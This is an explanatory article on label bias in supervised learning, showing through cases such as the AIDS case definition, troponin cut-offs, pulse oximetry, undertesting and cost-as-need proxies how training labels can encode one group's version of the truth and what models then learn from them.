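# Training labels that hold only one group's version of the ground truth

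## What does it mean for a label to hold one group's version of the truth?

Supervised machine learning trains a model on examples that already have an answer, such as a scan with its diagnosis or a comment marked as abusive or not. Engineers call these answers the ground truth. They train the model on some of these answers and test it on others, treating both sets as correct even when they aren't. Some errors come from carelessness, but others follow a pattern because the answer describes how a disease looks in one population, or how a remark sounds to one group of readers, and is wrong for other groups.

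In September 1982 the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) published its first definition of the syndrome now known as AIDS, based on 593 reports. According to *Evolution of the CDC's Case Definition of AIDS*, an appendix to a study for the US Congress, three quarters of the patients were men who have sex with men and about a quarter injected drugs. The illnesses that counted towards a diagnosis were the ones that troubled these patients most. Women with HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, could fall ill in other ways. The study itself, the Office of Technology Assessment's *The CDC's Case Definition of AIDS* (1992), cites small studies and case reports in which pelvic inflammatory disease, recurrent vaginal yeast infections and abnormal cervical cells were more common in women with HIV than in other women. None of these was on the CDC's list after two revisions. The Social Security Administration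 used the same list to judge disability claims, and critics feared that sick women were going without benefits as a result.

The other case is a comment about an ethnic group on a social network. Suppose four of five raters see nothing wrong with it, and the fifth, the only one who belongs to the group, finds it demeaning. The usual procedure is a majority vote, which keeps the label that most raters chose and discards the rest, so the comment enters the training data as harmless. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, describe this as a standing risk wherever the targeted group is a small part of the rater pool. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, collected ratings from group members and outsiders for 6,822 posts about eight groups and found that they disagreed on 27.5 percent of the posts. Outsiders tended to overlook harm in posts about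 Asian people, while in posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women they more often saw harm where members saw none. A language model wrote the original posts, so the rate of disagreement on a real platform may differ.

### Inputs, labels and what lies behind them

Each training example pairs an input X, such as a chest X-ray, with a label Y, such as "pneumonia" or "healthy". During training, the model guesses a label for each X, and a procedure measures how far the guesses are from the Ys and adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the average gap. After many rounds, the model can estimate P(Y | X) for a new X, which is the probability that an input like this one carries a given label. The procedure checks the guesses only against the labels, not against whether the patient actually has pneumonia.

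We need two more letters to show the difference. Z is the target condition we want to predict, here whether the patient has pneumonia. A is the patient's group, defined by sex, race, age, region or some other attribute. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023), a paper on medical imaging, uses these four letters and stresses that nobody observes Z directly, so models have to be trained on Y instead. A model that makes no errors on its data set will therefore reproduce whatever is wrong with the labels.

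A label is wrong when Y and Z differ. Label noise is random error unrelated to A, while label bias is error whose rate or direction differs between groups. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients with a disease. If the records miss 100 of them in each group, the errors are noise, but if they miss 50 in one group and 300 in the other, the errors are bias, which changes what a model can learn from the labels. For example, suppose 60 percent of patients with a certain kind of scan have the disease, and the missed cases are spread evenly across scans. With the noise, 54 percent of these scans have a positive label in both groups. With the bias, 57 percent do in the first group and 42 percent in the second, so a cut-off of one half would classify the second group's patients with such scans as healthy.

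People can make labeling errors tied to a group without any ill will. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, study labels that outline a structure in an image. Where contrast is low, people tend to draw the outline too tight or too loose. In photographs of skin, contrast varies with skin tone, so this tendency produces errors that depend on the patient's group.

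Under-representation is a different fault, though public discussion often runs the two together. It means too few cases from a group, and the few may all carry correct labels. Label bias can strike a group that supplies half the data. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, pulled them apart by experiment on seven data sets. To create under-representation they deleted a share of the disadvantaged group's training cases, up to all of them. To create label bias they left the cases in place and flipped a share *f* of the group's positive labels to negative:

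*f* = P(recorded label negative | original label positive, disadvantaged group)

Missing cases harmed that group less than the fairness literature had suggested, and flipped labels harmed it more. This is good evidence about how much harm the two artificial faults do relative to each other. But the comparison assumes the original labels are correct, and two of the seven data sets concern crime, where the paper describes the records as skewed against Black Americans.

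A proxy label is a recorded quantity that stands in for a target condition nobody measured. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, take as their main example a programme that offered extra care to patients with high predicted health costs. Cost stood in for need. The model predicted cost well for everyone, but at the same risk score Black patients had more active chronic conditions than white patients, because unequal access to care had held down what insurers spent on them. Re-arrest as a stand-in for reoffending, and past performance reviews as a stand-in for future job performance, work in the same way. (The "proxies" in the title by Ceccon and colleagues are something else: input features, such as a first name, that give away a person's group.)

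A proxy need not be biased. Mhasawade and colleagues offer a test for proxies that arise as a consequence of the target condition. In the notation used here, the label is unbiased if

P(Y | Z, A) = P(Y | Z)

or, in words, if knowing a person's group adds nothing about the label once one knows the person's true condition. Pure noise passes, however heavy it is. Health cost fails, since of two equally sick people the Black patient will on average have cost less.

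### Three disparities

Jones and colleagues use a causal diagram to show how a patient's group enters the data. They split the image X into the signs that the disease produces and the features that reveal the patient's group, such as breast tissue or the marks of a particular hospital's scanner. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) restates the resulting definition, that a data set is unbiased if, given the signs of disease, the features that reveal group give no further information about the label. Three kinds of causal path can violate that condition.

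In a *prevalence disparity*, group membership affects the condition itself, so the disease is more common among one group's cases. For example, a collection of skin-lesion photographs includes only people who reached a dermatology clinic. If access to clinics differs by race, the share of malignant lesions in the collection will also differ by race, whatever the true rates are.

In a *presentation disparity*, the same condition looks different from one group to another. If one region refers patients for ultrasound later than another, the disease will appear more advanced in the first region's scans.

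In an *annotation disparity*, people in different groups are labelled by different criteria or with different accuracy. The disparity is in the labelling, not in the disease or its appearance. Jones and colleagues imagine a language model that converts radiology reports into labels for X-rays. If it handles English reports better than Spanish ones, patients in Spanish-speaking areas will have worse labels.

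The authors call all of these examples unfair, but each has a fair counterpart with the same diagram. Alzheimer's disease is more common in old people. Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density. A doctor who sees the same CT scan in a 45-year-old and an 80-year-old may rightly diagnose osteoporosis in only one of them, because age changes which explanation is more likely. A model should learn these differences, and hiding age from it makes it worse for everyone. If it learns from differences in the quality of Spanish-language labels, however, it repeats a labeling mistake.

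To tell fair disparities from unfair ones, Jones and colleagues suggest imagining the model used in a setting free of bias and asking whether the disparity would remain. Age would still raise the risk of Alzheimer's, but the late referrals would be gone. This is a useful working rule, but it depends on a prior judgment about what a setting free of bias would look like. Jones and colleagues accept this, and expect that a medical ethicist will often have to make that judgment. It cannot be made from the data, because the fair and unfair versions of each disparity can produce identical data sets.

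The scheme's main examples assume that the label derives from the condition, as a confirmed diagnosis or a patient's later outcome does. Very often, though, somebody assigns the label by looking at X and applying a criterion to what is visible, so the label depends on how the condition appears. Jones and colleagues mention this arrangement only in passing, for the drawing of outlines, yet it is how a presentation disparity turns into wrong labels. Suppose a disease looks different in men and women, and the criterion describes men. A rater who applies it with perfect consistency will mislabel sick women. The resulting data set would count as unbiased under Jones and Glocker's definition, because patients with the same visible signs get the same label whatever their sex. But it fails Mhasawade and colleagues' test, because among people who are truly ill the label still depends on sex.

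### Whether there is a fact to miss

So far, calling a label "wrong" has meant assuming that there is a truth it doesn't match. That assumption holds only for some labels, and there are three situations to distinguish.

**A fact exists, but the criterion misses it in one group.** AIDS is an example. Severe damage to the immune system is a fact about a patient, and a count of CD4 cells, a type of white blood cell, measures it in either sex. In January 1993 CDC began counting as AIDS any HIV infection with fewer than 200 of these cells per microlitre of blood, and it added three illnesses to its list, including invasive cervical cancer. Reported cases rose by 151 percent among females and 105 percent among males, according to CDC's *Impact of the Expanded AIDS Surveillance Case Definition*. The gap between those figures exaggerates how much more often the old list had missed women, because,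 as the agency noted, the epidemic was also changing. Women's share of cases is a better guide. It was 16.7 percent under the new criteria and 15.1 percent under the old ones, so by 1993 the old list was missing a great many people of both sexes, and women only slightly more often. The 1987 revision had exposed a larger difference, since women were 15 percent of the patients who met only the new definition and 9 percent of those who met the earlier one. More careful doctors would not have helped in either year, because doctors were already applying the list correctly.

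**A fact exists, but the record of it is less reliable for one group.** The criterion is sound but applied unevenly. The Spanish-language X-ray reports are an example, and the CD4 count could become another. Before the change, OTA warned that poorer women and people who inject drugs might have less access to the blood test. If so, more of them would go uncounted even though the test works equally well in every body. The remedy, in principle, is to apply the same sound criterion to everyone, but that doesn't help when the criterion itself misses one group's disease.

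**Whether a text is offensive depends on whom one asks.** Fleisig and colleagues point out that the same text may truly offend some people and not others. The label then has no single Z behind it, only a Z for each group or person, and the question "is this comment offensive?" is incomplete without "to whom?". A majority vote gives the answer for most of the raters, but the resulting label doesn't state this. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined HateXplain, a collection of posts that raters had labelled for hate speech, and found that 42.6 percent of all disagreement was between "hateful" and "merely offensive". They read this as a sign that raters set the threshold for hate in different places. The figure counts disagreement among individual raters, so it does not by itself show that thresholds differ by group, but it does show how much a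 seemingly factual label can depend on where raters draw the line.

The natural response is to ask the people a comment targets. Fleisig and colleagues defend this on two grounds: the targets bear the harm, and they are likely to know most about it. The first is an argument about who ought to decide, and it holds even if there is no correct answer. The second implies that there is a correct answer and outsiders are worse at judging it, which would make part of the problem one of unreliable records. A 2019 experiment that Fleisig and colleagues cite gives the second argument some support. Raters became less likely to call a text in African American English offensive once they knew it was in that dialect. Because this information changed their ratings, part of the disagreement came from not having it.

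Members of a targeted group also disagree with one another. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of how moderation systems treat slurs that communities have reclaimed, objects that dividing people into insiders and outsiders hides the differences among insiders. Suvarna and colleagues concede that their own group scores do the same. A label from the targeted group is still one version of the answer, though it may be the one that most deserves to count.

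### Pain as a test of the boundary

A pain label describes one person's experience, whereas a label for whether a comment is offensive has to serve many readers who differ, each an authority only on their own reaction. Like offence, pain can be reported only by the person who feels it, and no instrument can measure it directly. But there is still a fact about whether a patient is in pain. If a doctor writes "no pain" about a patient who is in pain, the doctor is mistaken, and there is no second group for whom the entry is true. How the label might misrepresent that fact depends on what is used as the label. An X-ray grade that stands for the source of the pain may rest on a criterion that misses some causes. A clinician's note may record some patients' complaints less faithfully than others'. The patient's own score out of ten avoids both problems, but no outside check can establish that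 one person's seven equals another's. Comparing pain between people is therefore closer to judging offence, where the answer depends on whom one asks.

What a writer felt is harder still to establish, because raters see only the words. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) compares how insiders and outsiders label emotion in tweets written in African American Vernacular English. Insiders generally identified more emotion, but outsiders saw disgust more often in the tweets with the most dialect. The study tests models against the insiders' labels, which it treats as a "silver" substitute for the gold standard it lacks. Familiarity with a dialect is a good reason to trust one set of readers over another, but settling what the writer felt would take the writer's own account, which a tweet doesn't come with.

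## How does one group's version get into the labels?

Engineers mostly take training labels from existing records, such as laboratory results, sensor readings, bills or teachers' grades. Other people set the rules for making those records, for other purposes, and the rules may suit one group better than another. Researchers have documented at least five ways this can happen, which damage the labels differently.

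### A cut-off that suits men better than women

Damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin into the blood. Doctors diagnose a heart attack (myocardial infarction) when a patient has signs that the heart is short of oxygen and a troponin level above a cut-off. The international definition sets the cut-off at the 99th centile of a healthy population, the level that only one healthy person in a hundred exceeds. That level is about twice as high in men as in women.

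Shah, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women*, measured what this does to diagnosis. They followed 1,126 consecutive patients, 504 of them women, who came to the Royal Infirmary of Edinburgh with a suspected heart attack or a related condition between August and October 2012. The laboratory ran an older troponin test and a more sensitive new one on every patient, but the treating doctors saw only the older result. Two cardiologists then reviewed each case and decided who had had a type 1 heart attack, the spontaneous kind that most people mean by the term. They did this under three rules, with cut-offs in nanograms per litre:

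| Test and cut-off | Women diagnosed | Men diagnosed |
|---|---|---|
| Older test, 50 for everyone | 55 | 117 |
| New test, 26 for everyone | 80 | 142 |
| New test, 16 for women and 34 for men | 111 | 131 |

If we take the last row as the truth, the diagnoses that guided care had a recall of 50 percent for women and 89 percent for men. Sex-specific cut-offs account for only part of the gap. Replacing the older test with the more sensitive one identifies 25 of the 56 extra women, and adding a separate cut-off for women identifies the other 31.

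A criterion can fail one group even when that group took part in setting it. Neither of the shared cut-offs came from men alone. The older test's cut-off of 50 was the lowest concentration at which it gave consistent results. The manufacturer of the new test set its cut-off of 26 using 4,590 samples from healthy men and women together. A pooled limit is too high for women and too low for men, and in Edinburgh it also gave the diagnosis to 11 more men than the male limit did.

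A lower cut-off always produces more diagnoses, so these counts can't show that the extra women really had heart attacks, and no independent test existed to check. Shah and colleagues therefore compared the women on measures that don't depend on troponin. The 56 had similar clinical characteristics and heart tracings to the women whom both tests identified. Within a year, 14 of the 56 (25 percent) had died or had another heart attack, against 24 percent of the women whom both tests identified and 4 percent of the women with no diagnosis. The 25 percent is a rough estimate because the group was small. Some of the harm may also have come from lack of care. Only one of the 56 had an angiogram, an X-ray of the coronary arteries, compared with 26 of the 55 women whose doctors knew about the raised troponin.

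Lee, Ferry and colleagues (2019), in *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome*, tested whether making the missed diagnoses helped women, in a trial with 48,282 patients. Ten Scottish hospitals switched, in random order, from the older test to the new one with separate cut-offs for women and men. The new cut-offs raised the number of women diagnosed with heart muscle injury by 42 percent and the number of men by 6 percent. In the year after admission, 17 percent of the injured women had another heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease, compared with 18 percent before the switch. After adjustment for differences between the patients, there was no sign of a benefit. The hazard ratio was 1.11 (95 percent confidence interval 0.92 to 1.33), where a figure below 1 would mean fewer events after the switch.

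This doesn't show that the old labels were right, because doctors went on treating women less. After the switch, 15 percent of the injured women had a procedure to reopen or bypass a blocked artery, compared with 34 percent of the men. The new limits also seem to pick out comparable patients in both sexes, since the newly identified women and men had nearly the same risk over the year, 13 and 14 percent, compared with 2 or 3 percent for patients without injury. But the trial suggests that the Edinburgh study overstated the number of missed heart attacks. Type 1 diagnoses in women rose by 25 percent in the trial, whereas they doubled in the earlier study. Among the newly identified women for whom the reviewers could agree on a diagnosis, only 32 percent had a type 1 heart attack. The trial also changed the test and the cut-offs together, so we can't tell from it what separate limits add to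 the new test.

Lee, Doudesis and colleagues (2023) found more encouraging results in a longer follow-up, *Implementation of a high sensitivity cardiac troponin I assay*. The switch was associated with fewer deaths and heart attacks among the reclassified patients over five years. This analysis of the trial was observational, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison.

The profession has since changed the criterion. The European Society of Cardiology's *Fifth universal definition of myocardial infarction* (2026), issued in August with three other heart organisations, calls sex-specific limits necessary to avoid a systematic bias against recognising injury in women. According to HCPLive's *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction Replaces Numerical MI Type System* (2026), the document is a consensus statement and not a clinical guideline, so hospitals may adopt it at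 different speeds. One of the task force's chairs, Nicholas Mills, co-wrote both Scottish studies. Hospitals' older records keep the older labels, and a model trained on them learns the older rule. The standard severity grade for arthritic knees may be another criterion of this kind.

### An instrument that reads dark skin differently

A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines red and infrared light through a fingertip. It uses the light that gets through to estimate oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. Pigment in the skin also absorbs light, which can make the estimate inaccurate. Drawing blood from an artery and measuring the oxygen in a laboratory is more exact.

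Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes of each other from hospital patients. They counted how often the blood sample showed a dangerously low oxygen level, below 88 percent, when the oximeter showed a reassuring 92 to 96 percent. At the University of Michigan's hospital, the count was 88 of 749 measurements from Black patients (11.7 percent) and 99 of 2,778 from white patients (3.6 percent). In intensive care data from 178 other hospitals, the shares were 17.0 and 6.2 percent. The study used the race in patients' records, which is only a rough guide to skin colour, and doctors draw arterial blood mainly from very sick people, but neither limitation would easily produce a threefold difference.

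During the pandemic, oximeter readings helped decide who received drugs for COVID-19. In *Racial and Ethnic Discrepancy in Pulse Oximetry and Delayed Identification of Treatment Eligibility Among Patients With COVID-19*, Fawzy, Wu and colleagues (2022) found the same hidden oxygen shortage in 28.5 percent of Black patients and 17.2 percent of white patients with paired measurements. They also estimated that oximeters were slower to reveal when Black patients had become eligible for treatment, at a rate 29 percent lower than for white patients.

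Such devices reached the market partly because of who they were tested on. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's 2013 guidance, a manufacturer could test an oximeter on as few as ten people, of whom only two had to have dark skin. In January 2025 the agency proposed a minimum of 150 participants across a measured range of skin tones.

If a hospital built a model to warn of low oxygen and defined "low" as an oximeter reading below 88 percent, every patient Sjoding and colleagues counted would enter the training data as a healthy example. Checking the labels against oximeter readings later would not expose the error. Software that turns radiologists' written reports into labels can introduce errors in the same way.

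### Patients whom nobody tested

Labels can be wrong because a patient was never tested. Models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often take their labels from laboratory results, and researchers commonly record a patient without a result as not having the disease. They do this because training only on tested patients would discard most of the data, and the model might not work for anyone else. But doctors don't test every group equally, so the true answer is missing more often for some groups than for others. In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) call this difference in testing rates *disparate censorship*. Their examples include lower rates of colon cancer screening for Black patients and biased heart examinations for women.

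Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, write the mechanism as a product:

recorded label = true label × tested

The true label is 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one, and "tested" is 1 for a patient who was tested and 0 for one who wasn't. The product is 1 only for a sick patient who was tested. The formula assumes a perfect test, but Chang and colleagues point out that the second factor can also stand for "tested, and the test was right", so the same formula covers the faulty oximeter.

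In a simple example, two groups of 1,000 patients each include 100 infected people. Doctors test 900 patients in the first group and 600 in the second, choosing within each group without regard to who is infected. On average, the records will show 90 infections in the first group and 60 in the second. The other 10 infected patients in the first group and 40 in the second will be labeled healthy. A model that learns from these records can rate the second group as safer, even though both groups have the same infection rate. If doctors then use the model's scores to decide whom to test, they will test the second group even less, and the next set of labels will be worse.

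A group at higher risk should get more tests, so unequal testing rates are not always a mistake. Chang and colleagues therefore define *undertesting* as a lower chance of being tested than other patients at the same level of risk. Equal testing rates can hide it. If one group is ill much more often and doctors test both groups at the same rate, some patients in the sicker group are probably going without a test that an equally ill patient in the other group would get.

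Missing tests can also weaken labels that experts assign with care. In the Scottish troponin trial, two physicians independently reviewed the records of every patient with a raised result, and a third resolved disagreements. But only 22 percent of the women with myocardial injury had received an angiogram, compared with 43 percent of the men. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their panel may have underdiagnosed type 1 heart attacks in women because of this difference. The problem is milder here than the formula describes, because the panel had other evidence and didn't treat a missing angiogram as a negative result.

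### Spending in place of need

Mhasawade and colleagues take their main example, a care programme, from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). The study used the risk scores that a commercial algorithm had given to 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients for the programme if their predicted cost was above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Among patients in equal health, Black patients had cost $1,801 less per year than white patients.

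An illness enters this label only when a patient gets an appointment, travels to it and receives treatment that someone pays for. Spending differed in kind as well as amount. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Because of the gap in spending, Black patients had to be sicker than other patients to reach the same cut-off on predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that if the hospital had applied the same illness threshold to everyone, the Black share of the patients it put forward automatically would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

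They then trained new models on the same hospital's data and changed only the target. When the model predicted total cost, 14.1 percent of the patients in the top 3 percent were Black. When it predicted the number of active chronic conditions, 26.7 percent were. The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients. Black patients had a combined 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. With a target that combined health and cost, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758.

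This is unusually strong evidence that the label caused the harm, because the patients and the input data stayed the same. It also explains why a more accurate model would not have helped. Mhasawade and colleagues show that fitting a separate model to each group can improve predictions of a biased proxy but make decisions less fair, because the models capture the gap in spending more exactly. Even with the new target, people with poor access to care may still look healthier than they are, because a chronic condition counts only after a doctor has diagnosed and recorded it.

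### Teachers, names and essay-scoring software

When grades are used as labels, each label is one person's judgment of another's work. If one group of pupils receives lower grades, we can't tell from the grades alone whether the teachers are biased or the work is weaker. Quinn (2020), in *Experimental Evidence on Teachers' Racial Bias in Student Evaluation*, avoided this problem by giving 1,549 teachers the same piece of writing by a seven- or eight-year-old. In one version the child mentioned a brother called Dashawn, which suggests a Black family, and in the other a brother called Connor, which suggests a white family. Each teacher saw one version, chosen at random.

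Teachers first judged, without guidance, whether the writing was below, at or above the level for the child's school year. About 35 percent rated the writing by Connor's sibling at or above that level, compared with about 30 percent for Dashawn's sibling, a difference of 4.7 percentage points. The difference disappeared when teachers used a rubric that described what each score required. This suggests that vague standards leave room for assumptions about the child. But the experiment used only one short text and one pair of names, and teachers using a rubric judge something narrower than whether the writing is good enough for the year. A rubric can also be wrong if it rewards features that only some pupils learned to use.

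Companies train essay-scoring software on grades like these and judge it mainly by how well it agrees with human graders. *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2012) examined an early commercial system on two large American tests. Human and machine scores were close for most groups, but the software gave higher scores than human graders did to test takers from mainland China and lower scores to African Americans. The software measured features such as grammar and length, so it could add errors that the human graders hadn't made.

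Later systems learned from the whole text. Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, trained a language model on human scores for American pupils' persuasive essays. The model agreed well with the graders, but it also passed on the gaps in their scores and slightly widened them, favouring girls over boys and white pupils over Black pupils. The model could only weakly predict a pupil's group from the essay. The study didn't give different graders the same essay under different names, so we can't say how much of the original gap was bias.

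Teachers can now ask a general-purpose chatbot for a grade without training it on essay scores. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias in Essay Scoring?*, tried this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on more than 25,000 essays. The model made larger scoring errors for non-native English speakers when it correctly identified them as non-native. Removing one set of biased grades from the training data therefore does not guarantee fair scores.

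### Which cases go missing

The effect of missing cases on a model depends on which cases are missing as well as how many. Suppose 100 patients are infected, 60 with a fever and 40 without, and 40 of the 100 are missing from the records. If doctors chose at random whom to test, the records will include about 36 cases with fever and 24 without. A model trained on them will underestimate how common the infection is, but it will still have examples of both forms. If doctors tested only people with a fever, the records will include all 60 cases with fever and none of the others. Every infected patient without a fever will be labeled "healthy", and the model will learn to classify such patients that way.

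The loss in Quinn's experiment is closer to random than in the other four. The two versions of the text differed only in a name, so the quality of the writing didn't determine which child was judged more harshly. Even so, a slightly harsher standard mostly affects work near the borderline. Oximeters also miss borderline cases more often, because a patient whose oxygen is far too low will usually set off the alarm despite an error of a few points. But the error varies from one reading to the next, so some patients of nearly every kind remain in the records.

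Under the older troponin rule, no woman with a moderately raised level, between 17 and 49 nanograms per litre, could receive the diagnosis. All the women the rule missed were in that range. Majority vote similarly excludes every comment that only a minority of raters find demeaning from the "demeaning" label. Using health spending to measure need understates the need of Black patients in general, and almost entirely leaves out illnesses for which a patient never saw a doctor.

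The effect of unequal testing depends on how doctors choose whom to test. If they test a random share of each group, the missed cases are random within the group. But doctors usually test the patients who seem most at risk, and if they require stronger signs from one group, the labels miss that group's less obvious cases. Chang and colleagues model this with a risk threshold for each group, above which every patient is tested. They had to give patients below the threshold a small chance of being tested too, because otherwise the labels might contain nothing a model could use to learn about them.

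## What does a model learn from such labels?

A model trained on faulty labels learns to predict the labels, faults included. The arithmetic of training explains why. Suppose 100 patients have scans that a model can't tell apart, and 60 of these scans carry the label "ill". The model must give all 100 the same score *p*, between 0 and 1. One common measure of error is the squared difference between score and label, counting "ill" as 1 and "healthy" as 0. A score of 1 gives an average error of 0.40, a score of 0.5 gives 0.25, and a score of 0.6 gives 0.24, which is the lowest possible. If a share *s* of the labels is positive, the average error is

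*s*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *s*)*p*² = *s*(1 − *s*) + (*p* − *s*)²

The score affects only the last term, which is zero when *p* equals *s*. *Dynamics to decision* (2026), a mathematical paper on classifiers, gives this proof and a similar one for cross-entropy, another standard measure of error.

The share *s* is P(Y | X), so the best score depends only on the labels. In the earlier example of label bias, 60 percent of the second group's patients with a certain kind of scan were ill, but only 42 percent had a positive label. A larger model or more records labeled the same way would bring their score closer to 0.42, not 0.60.

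Errors that fall at random on all labels do much less damage. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets out a result that goes back to work by Angluin and Laird in 1988. If every label has the same chance *r* of being flipped, and *r* is below one half, then on average

disagreement with the labels = *r* + (1 − 2*r*) × true error rate

When *r* = 0.2, a model that is wrong about 10 percent of cases will disagree with 26 percent of the labels, and a model that is wrong about 20 percent will disagree with 32 percent. The better model still disagrees with fewer labels, so a procedure that picks the model with the fewest disagreements can still find it. But the difference shrinks from 10 percentage points to 6, and the standard guarantee requires about 2.8 times as many examples.

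Systematic errors reduce accuracy more than random ones, even when few labels are wrong. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) estimates that in a text classifier with 3.5 percent of its labels wrong, random errors reduce accuracy by about 0.1 points. Errors that replace a label with one easily confused with it reduce accuracy by about 1.3 points.

### A worked example

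When the error rate differs between groups, a worse model can score higher against the labels than a better one. For example, a dataset might cover 1,000 people, 800 in group A and 200 in group B. In each group 20 percent are ill, 160 people in A and 40 in B. The labels are right about everyone in A, but they list 24 of the 40 ill people in B as healthy. A model learns the label probabilities exactly and flags anyone whose probability of being labelled ill is above 0.5. How many ill people it finds in B depends on which 24 are mislabelled and on whether the model can tell the groups apart.

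Suppose first that all ill people, and nobody else, show sign M, and that nothing in the input reveals a person's group. The 24 ill people wrongly labelled negative are a random selection of the ill people in B. Of the 200 people with M, 176 have a positive label, so P(label | M) = 176/200 = 0.88. The model flags all 200, so its recall in B is 100 percent. It is more accurate than its training labels because the correct labels in A outweigh the wrong ones in B.

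If the input also reveals the group and nothing else changes, the model can learn a separate probability for people in B who show M, which is 16/40 = 0.4. That is below the cut-off, so the model flags nobody in B. Its recall there is zero, compared with 40 percent for the labels themselves.

Finally, suppose the disease takes two forms and the diagnostic criterion covers only one. All the ill people in A and 16 of those in B show sign M, while the other 24 in B show sign F. The labels are positive for everyone with M and negative for everyone with F, so the model learns to classify people with F as healthy. Its recall in B is 40 percent whether or not it is given each person's group, because the sign already determines the label.

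| Ill people the records miss | Recall in A | Recall in B | Accuracy against the labels | Accuracy against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 at random, group hidden | 100% | 100% | 97.6% | 100% |
| 24 at random, group visible | 100% | 0% | 98.4% | 96.0% |
| The 24 with sign F | 100% | 40% | 100% | 97.6% |

Anyone who had only the labels to go by would rate the model that finds every ill person as the worst of the three.

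The model that misses all the ill people in B would be easy to repair. It gives them a score of 0.4 and healthy people a score of 0, so a cut-off of 0.3 would find them all. Its AUC against the truth is 1.0. No cut-off can separate people with sign F from healthy people, because both have the same score. More records would not help, because every new case of F would also be labelled "healthy".

The example is tidier than real data. Recall falls to zero only if the records miss more than half of the ill people in B and the sign settles the diagnosis. Real signs are usually less certain. If the records miss a random quarter of a group's cases, a patient whose true probability of illness is 0.9 will score about 0.68, and the model will still flag that patient. Only patients with a true probability between 0.5 and 0.67 will lose their diagnosis.

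### More information can make a model worse

In the example, revealing the group raised accuracy against the labels from 97.6 to 98.4 percent and lowered accuracy against the truth from 100 to 96 percent. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) proves the general result that a feature can improve predictions of a biased label and harm predictions of the truth. In the simplest form of the theorem, this happens when the feature is positively correlated with one and negatively with the other, after accounting for the model's other features. Engineers often give a model every available feature because they expect it to ignore whatever doesn't help. That reasoning is sound when the label differs from the truth only by independent random error, but it can fail when the label is biased.

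Their main illustration is a model that predicts arrests as a stand-in for crime. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but police patrol only one of their neighbourhoods heavily. It takes fewer offences to build up an arrest record there, so the person who lives there has probably offended less and, if the neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, will probably offend less in future. That person is also more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to the model's inputs will therefore make it better at predicting arrests and worse at predicting offences.

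An engineer can't tell from the theorem which features to remove. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on 25,918 real arrest cases, but they had to simulate the offences, because nobody has a record of crimes that police never learned about. Whether including the neighbourhood helped or hurt depended on what they assumed about its effect on crime.

### Can the model tell the groups apart?

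Most models don't receive a patient's group as an input, but an image may give it away. For two groups, the label probability is a weighted average:

P(label | X) = P(label | X, group A) × P(group A | X) + P(label | X, group B) × P(group B | X)

In the worked example, suppose an ill person shows sign M and the rest of the image gives a probability *q* that the person belongs to B. The probability that the person is labelled ill is then 1 − 0.6*q*. This falls below 0.5 when *q* is above 0.83, so the model misses the diagnosis only if the rest of the image strongly suggests group B.

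Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, measured how strong the hints are. They trained models to predict sex, age, race or skin type from five collections of medical images, testing eleven combinations of collection and attribute. Separability, measured by how well the models predicted the attribute, ranged from an AUC of 0.64 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. The AUC was 0.89 for skin type in photographs of skin, and 0.94 and 0.95 for race in two collections of chest X-rays.

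They then mislabelled a random 25 percent of the positive cases in one group as negative, which imitates the cases that unequal testing misses. For each combination, they trained ten models on the faulty labels and ten on the originals, and tested all of them against the original labels. Where separability was below 0.9, neither group lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group tended to lose more accuracy as separability rose, and the other group was mostly unharmed.

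These results fit the formula, but they don't isolate the effect of separability. All six combinations with separability above 0.9 are chest X-rays, and all five below it are photographs of skin or the retina. Most of the chest X-rays show disease, so hiding a quarter of one group's positives changed roughly 4 to 14 percent of all labels, compared with roughly 1 to 5 percent in the other collections. Both retina combinations also use the same 420 images, too few to detect a modest loss. Some of the difference in results between high and low separability may therefore come from the share of wrong labels and the size of the collections.

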